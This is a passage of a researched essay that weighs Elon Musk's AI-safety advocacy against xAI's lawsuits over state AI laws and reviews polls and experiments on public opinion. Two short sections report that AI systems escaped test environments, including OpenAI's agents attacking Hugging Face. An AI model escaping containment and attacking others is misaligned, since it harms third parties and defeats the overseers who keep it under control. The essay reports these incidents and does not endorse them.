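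xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judges appeared sceptical of its arguments at a hearing on 18 November 2026, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

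xAI could oppose AB 2013 without contradicting Musk, since the law has little to do with catastrophe, but its legal argument is harder to reconcile with his advocacy. xAI wants the law judged by the strictest standard American courts apply to laws that affect speech, which few laws survive. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could also undo the disclosure duties in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Some of these duties would give a government or the public insight into frontier models. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief against xAI, told Transformer one could plausibly say that xAI "doesn't want government disclosure requirements for AI, period".

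Rashkovich is an opponent in the case, and a company's lawyers usually make every argument that might win. He also expects California to prevail. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group on the brief, used the same reasoning Musk had used with the governors. He compared the suit to an existential risk, with a low probability but enormous consequences if it went wrong.

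xAI could have avoided this conflict with Musk's own programme by arguing only that its trade secrets deserved protection. A company can share secrets with a public body that keeps them confidential, and Musk's agency could have worked that way.

### Colorado and the Justice Department

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Developers and users of such systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which included unjustified differences in outcome between protected groups. Violations could cost up to $20,000 each. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, describes four grounds:

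- The law would force xAI to change Grok's training and answers to suit the state's views on disputed subjects, and to make disclosures about bias, in violation of the First Amendment.
- It would regulate work done entirely outside Colorado, where xAI has no offices, and so interfere with commerce between states.
- Its main terms are too vague.
- It violates equal protection, because it treats unequal outcomes as discrimination but exempts systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

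The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, relying only on equal protection. According to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues' *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), the department objected both to the exemption and to the liability for unequal outcomes, which it said would push developers to discriminate to avoid being sued. President Trump had criticised the Colorado law by name in a December 2025 executive order and told the department to create a task force against state AI laws. The National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) calls the intervention the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under that order.

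The court has not ruled on any of these claims. xAI and Weiser jointly asked for a pause in enforcement, and a magistrate judge granted it on 27 April. Weiser will not enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI must file within 28 days of the state finishing its rules (Colorado Politics, *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules*, 2026). On 14 May, Colorado replaced the law with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). In October, Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) described enforcement as still suspended, with a hearing on the new rules due on the 26th.

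The defence mostly fits Colorado well. The law concerned unfair treatment by existing software, which Toby Walsh, but not Musk, had listed among his worries in 2017. Polis had signed it with reservations, and Weiser, its official defender, had also criticised it, so opposing it was not an extreme position.

One argument in the complaint is much harder to reconcile with Musk's record. KUNC quotes xAI arguing that the law would put Colorado's preferences ahead of "the national economic and security imperative of American AI dominance". Nine years earlier, in Providence, Musk had dismissed a similar objection, that rules would drive AI work to China.

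### Minnesota, and how far the arguments reach

xAI's third suit, filed on 27 July 2026, concerned a Minnesota ban on "nudification", the use of AI to add realistic intimate parts to a picture of a person. Penalties are $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a record of the case, shows that the judge refused an injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law's signing to sue. He did not consider whether the law was constitutional, and xAI appealed the same day. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which shows little sympathy for Musk or for such apps, still found real problems with the law because its wording was too broad. Opposing it therefore does not prove indifference to the victims, and again the subject is far from superintelligence.

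A stricter test of the defence is whether xAI's arguments would have worked against SB 1047, the catastrophic-risk bill that Musk endorsed in 2024.

| xAI's argument | Used against | Would it have threatened SB 1047? |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled speech | AB 2013, Colorado | Yes, because developers would have had to publish a safety protocol |
| Loss of trade secrets | AB 2013 | Hardly, because developers could redact them |
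| Vague terms | AB 2013, Colorado | Possibly, because nobody had defined an "unreasonable risk" from an AI model precisely |
| Burden on commerce between states | Colorado | Yes, because the bill covered developers wherever they were based |
| Equal protection | Colorado | No |
| Overbroad restriction on images | Minnesota | No |

Musk can consistently dislike Colorado's law and support California's bill, but it is harder for him to hold that a state may regulate xAI's work in Tennessee to prevent a catastrophe while letting xAI argue that states may not regulate work done outside their borders. A lawyer could try to distinguish the two cases, since courts may give a state more room when the harm is very great. xAI did not need to address this point, and Musk apparently never has.

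### The cancelled order of May 2026

A dispute from May 2026 raises a different problem for the defence, because the rule at issue was about frontier models. The White House had drafted an executive order under which AI companies would voluntarily submit their most capable models to federal agencies up to 90 days before release, so that officials could test them for dangerous abilities. The draft ruled out any mandatory licence. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled a few hours before the ceremony, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

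The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had persuaded Trump not to sign an AI safety order. According to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls from Musk, Zuckerberg, and Sacks*, the callers warned that reviews could slow AI development. "This is false," Musk wrote on X, adding that he still did not know what was in the order and that the president "only spoke to me after declining to sign" (Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, from the news agency AFP). Meta also said that Zuckerberg and Trump had spoken only afterwards.

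The Post is a serious newspaper and its account is specific, but the evidence about Musk is thinner than the evidence about Sacks. Politico quoted a White House official saying that Sacks had called Trump on the Thursday morning and derailed the order. Transformer's *Why the executive order debacle matters* calls Sacks the apparent ringleader and says only that Musk "reportedly" complained as well. Unnamed officials who were angry with Sacks had reasons to talk to reporters, and Musk had reasons to deny their account. Without a record of the calls, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

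Even if Musk's denial is entirely true, he did not say that he would have supported the draft or that he regretted its loss. It would have let public officials examine frontier models before release, which is the insight he had requested since 2017 and the arrangement he praised in Britain in 2023. After lobbying for nine years for a body to do this, he might have been expected to know what was in the order. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that Trump issued a different order in early June that asked companies for up to 30 days.

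### Three words and a signature, September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote after several incidents in which AI systems had broken out of test environments, including one in which OpenAI's models infiltrated another company. Sam Altman agreed and promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Musk wrote, "Dario is right." The Times of Israel's *Tech bosses Sam Altman and Elon Musk back slowing AI development* (2026) reproduces both posts.

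Musk's post is consistent with the pause letter, and this time he was openly running a competitor. The post did not commit xAI to anything. Altman, whom Musk had accused in court of betraying OpenAI's safety mission, offered a specific measure that would have given outsiders insight into the company. Musk could have made a similar offer for xAI but did not.

On 29 September Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on behalf of his AI company. The accord calls on companies to monitor their models' abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and put a board committee in charge. The other company signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Tesla Mag's *Accord sur la superintelligence* (2026) notes that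 Musk signed for "XAI", although xAI had by then become part of SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI. Musk has since said it will be renamed SpaceXSI, because Trump has ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*).

The accord asks for auditing that SB 53 left out and SB 1047 would have required every year. But it is not legally enforceable and sets no penalties, and its text says only that it might make sense to write the measures into law over time. Musk's 2017 argument about competition implies that the accord would fail once it became expensive to keep. A company might still sign it sincerely as a first step, and Musk had accepted such steps since Bletchley.

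In November 2026, after Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Musk, who had spent about $250 million supporting Republican candidates, replied, "It's a Brave New World" (Rediff, *Brave new world*, 2026). The reply could be approval, mockery or a joke about the election. He had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause three years earlier, when his company had no model to stop training, but he did not say whether he wanted a pause now.

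## Surveys, media studies and experiments on the effect of his warnings

Musk had little visible effect on the laws he asked for, but he could still have changed what journalists wrote about AI or what voters wanted done about it. Researchers have studied press coverage, public opinion and people's reactions to warnings about AI, but rarely Musk himself, so most of their evidence bears on him only indirectly.

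### Newspapers and Twitter

Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. The Oxford Internet Institute reported in its announcement of the results, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*, that 12 per cent of the articles mentioned Musk. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, six times as many as relied on government sources. About twice as many articles therefore mentioned Musk as relied on government sources, though it is easier to be mentioned than to be used as a source.

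Articles that named Musk did not necessarily repeat his warning, and could have been about Tesla or his quarrel with Zuckerberg. Nearly 60 per cent of the coverage was about new products, company announcements and other industry initiatives, and Brennen and Nielsen concluded that it treated AI mainly as a private commercial matter and undercut the role of public action. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics and discrimination. None of this appears to match Musk's agenda, but the study has no figures from before 2014, so it cannot rule out that the press would have paid even less attention to regulation without him.

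Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, used Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find out when people began to associate AI with risk. They relied on the theory of the social amplification of risk, which holds that people learn about most dangers second-hand, and that whoever passes on a warning can make the danger seem larger or smaller. The risks that people associated with AI were mostly existential ones, which became a popular topic after the fourth quarter of 2014. No AI disaster had happened, and Neri and Cozman traced the change to experts who took public positions.

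Musk made his demon remark at MIT on 24 October 2014, so the timing is consistent with his influence, but also with that of several other people. Stephen Hawking told the BBC in early December that AI could end humanity. That month the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) attributed the "buzzing" in the media to Musk, to Hawking and to Bostrom's book. Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and a fourth scientist had already warned readers of The Independent on 1 May, in an article prompted by the film *Transcendence*, as a University of Nottingham blog recounts. To separate these influences, researchers would have to trace who passed on whose message, a network analysis that Neri and Cozman left for later work.

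Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, compiled a chronology of warnings about AI made between 2014 and 2018 by prominent people whose knowledge of the field Galanos considered questionable. Galanos's talk *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk* singled out Musk and Hawking as popularisers who influenced the policy debate in those years. A chronology can show that Musk spoke before officials took up a subject, but they might have taken it up anyway. Officials were also slow to take up existential risk. The Obama administration's 2016 report on AI considered superintelligence but concluded that such long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy, although Musk says he had warned Obama in person in 2015.

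### What polls asked and what people answered

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018, three months after Musk's appearance in Austin. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and the foundation Good Ventures funded the research. Each respondent saw one of three statements, that AI, robots, or both "require careful management", and 82 per cent agreed.

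Agreement with this statement is weak evidence for Musk's influence. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*, the wording came from a 2017 survey in the European Union. Europeans had given similar answers, although Musk had made most of his appeals in the United States. The statement also leaves open who should manage AI, so someone who wanted companies to do it without any new law could agree.

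Zhang and Dafoe also asked about 13 specific problems, showing each person five at random. Respondents thought privacy violations, cyberattacks, surveillance and online manipulation were the most likely to affect many Americans within ten years. The item closest to Musk's fear, an accident with a critical AI system that kills at least a tenth of humanity, was among those they thought least likely. Newspapers had covered privacy heavily that spring because of the scandal over Facebook and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. If the news shaped people's priorities, that story had more influence than Musk's warnings.

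Respondents also had little confidence in the kind of regulator Musk wanted. Only 26 per cent had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in the federal government to manage AI in the public interest, compared with 41 per cent for technology companies.

Later polls asked about rules and pauses more directly.

| When | What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Government regulation of AI (Harris, for the research organisation MITRE) | 82% in favour |
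| January 2023 | A federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs and medical devices (Monmouth University) | 55% in favour, 41% against |
| April 2023 | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development (YouGov) | 58–61% in favour and 19–23% against, depending on the wording |
| 2024 | An immediate stop to developing, training and using powerful AI systems, which would be "forbidden for the time being" | 41% in favour, among people who mostly liked the Republican Party |

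Monmouth's question came closest to what Musk had been proposing since 2017, including the comparison with drugs, and it drew a much smaller majority than the vaguer question two months earlier. Both polls preceded the pause letter, so the letter cannot have created the majority for regulation. The 2024 question comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), a study of how voters judge the use of AI in politics. The question goes further than the pause letter, which had a time limit and did not cover existing products, yet about two in five of the 1,477 respondents said yes. On a scale from 1 (AI rules should put safety first) to 7 (they should put innovation first), respondents averaged 3.14, slightly on the side of safety.

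Poll results on SB 1047 varied greatly with the wording of the question. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled Californians three times in the summer of 2024 and found that support for the bill rose from 59 to 70 per cent. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, published a poll in which 28 per cent supported it and 46 per cent opposed it. The Chamber had told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency and could expose small start-ups to fines of tens of millions of dollars, but the bill's spending thresholds would have exempted nearly all small start-ups.

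Opinion has stayed favourable to regulation since then. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025) found in an August 2024 survey that 58 per cent of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. According to the review of surveys in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), concern about risks appears to have grown where pollsters have repeated the same question.

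### Why a rise after a speech proves little

Polls taken before and after a speech cannot show whether Musk caused any of that growth. If support for regulation is 55 per cent before he speaks and 60 per cent a month later, the five-point rise combines the effect of the speech with that of everything else that happened that month. Isolating the speech's effect requires knowing what support would have been without it, which the two polls do not measure.

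Musk's warnings usually coincided with other events that could affect public opinion. The pause letter reached the press two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 and four months after it released ChatGPT, which millions of people had tried. Musk's post about SB 1047 came at the end of the rise that the AI Policy Institute measured, after weeks of news about the bill and a round of amendments. Public interest can also lead to the warnings, since Musk often spoke because people were already interested. At MIT he was answering a question from the audience, and he complained about missing oversight in December 2022, a day after ChatGPT's release.

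*Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that measures American opinion daily, found that from December 2024 Republicans supported AI development more than Democrats did. Musk had campaigned for Donald Trump, so he might have contributed to the change. But the project suggests another explanation, that people view powerful technologies more favorably when their own party holds power, and Republicans had just won the presidency and both houses of Congress.

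A single survey also cannot show whether Musk's warnings changed people's attitudes. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used answers from 1,099 Americans in 2023 to relate trust and perceived risk to support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. It accounted for how often people came across AI news, but it was exploratory and can show only which attitudes occur together. Hearing Musk's warnings may make people worry, but people who are already worried may also seek them out.

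### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

An experiment avoids these difficulties by randomly choosing who sees a message, so a large enough difference between the groups' answers can be attributed to the message. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used this method in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* to test the complaint Toby Walsh and others had made about Musk in 2017, that talk of superintelligence distracts from the harm AI already does.

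Three online experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

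The catastrophic headlines modestly raised participants' average rating of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered the rated impact of such harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. There was no such fall in the third. Participants thought present harms more likely than catastrophes regardless of what they had read.

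This is good evidence against the complaint among newspaper readers, though each person read only five headlines and Musk repeated his warning for ten years. Politicians are different because their time is limited. At the first AI Insight Forum each guest had three minutes to speak, and a minute spent on human extinction could not be spent on biased algorithms, whatever voters thought. The experiments also did not test Musk's effect as a speaker, since Hoes and Gilardi varied the message and not the person giving it.

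### Does it matter who gives the warning?

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta gave 2,142 Americans a text about either AI's environmental benefits or its environmental harms, attributed to a scientist or a journalist, and compared them with a control group that read neither text.

Participants rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies from −100 to 100. The control group averaged about 42. Texts about environmental harms raised support by 5.4 points, while texts about benefits lowered it by 4.2, a drop that could be due to chance. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message affected only one of the many outcomes measured, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI, and with so many outcomes this result could easily be due to chance.

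That may be only weak evidence that Musk's name added little to his argument, because an unnamed scientist and an unnamed journalist are both fairly neutral figures, whereas by 2025 most Americans had an opinion of Musk. Research on partisan speakers is also inconclusive. In a master's thesis at Oxford, Berry showed made-up tweets to Americans to test whether signals from their own party's leaders changed their views on regulating online speech, and found no consistent effect.

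Some evidence on Musk himself comes from surveys about cars. PsyPost, in *Elon Musk's political persona linked to waning interest in Teslas among liberals*, reported surveys in which liberals became increasingly reluctant to buy a Tesla compared with electric cars in general. This reluctance was associated with a poor opinion of Musk, while conservatives' opinions of him made no apparent difference to their plans. If opinions about AI worked in the same way, his support for a rule might put liberals off without winning over conservatives. However, the surveys only show a correlation, and people who would never buy his cars can still agree with his warnings.

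The closest thing to a test of Musk as a messenger on AI is two rounds of focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women used a dial to register their reactions to scripts about AI risk. The first-round script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

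The script named Musk with two other men, so a listener who distrusted Altman could have rejected all three. Conservatives might otherwise have been expected to respond well to Musk's name, since he had by then spent two years supporting Republican candidates. Engagious did not publish the number of participants or say who paid for the research, and focus groups are too small to represent the public.

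For the second round, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many participants had not heard of the incident and were horrified, and Engagious reported a sizeable persuasive effect. The firm also changed other parts of the script, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, the incident seems to have persuaded listeners when the three names had not, which fits Musk's complaint to the governors in 2017 that people would not react until they saw the harm.

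Participants also supported six specific policies, including incident reports, federal testing and a way to switch a system off in a crisis, whether or not they feared catastrophe. Conservatives were more receptive to such measures than to the general idea of "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. These findings are less favorable to Musk's approach, since for most of the decade he had asked for a regulator and left the measures for later.

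### An experiment that would isolate his effect

No published study seems to have tested whether Musk's name changes what people think about AI rules, although the experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign participants to four groups that read either nothing, a short argument for regulation with no name attached, the same argument under Musk's name, or the same argument under an AI scientist's name. Musk and Yoshua Bengio both signed the pause letter, so researchers could truthfully attribute a passage from it to either man. Comparing the group that saw Musk's name with the group that saw no name would separate the effect of his name from the effect of the argument.

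Everybody would then answer a question about a specific rule, such as mandatory testing before release. The experiment would have to be large. For a yes-or-no question, a common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *δ*²,

where *p* is the share who say yes and *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference of that size if it exists. If about half of people say yes and the difference is five percentage points, each group needs 16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025 = 1,600 people, or 6,400 in total. Because Musk's name could easily push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, researchers would want that many from each party, so 12,800. Detecting a difference of two points would take 10,000 people in every group.

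Such an experiment would measure the effect of Musk's name today, but not in 2014, when he was known mainly for cars and rockets, or in 2017, before he had endorsed a presidential candidate from either party. For those years researchers would need daily records, such as counts of articles and posts about AI risk before and after he spoke. The MIT remark is a good candidate because he was answering an unplanned question, so it is unlikely to have coincided with another event about AI. Bostrom's book had been out for months, so a jump in the following days could reasonably be credited to Musk. The cause of any change over a longer period would be unclear, because Hawking gave his own warning to the BBC less than six weeks later.
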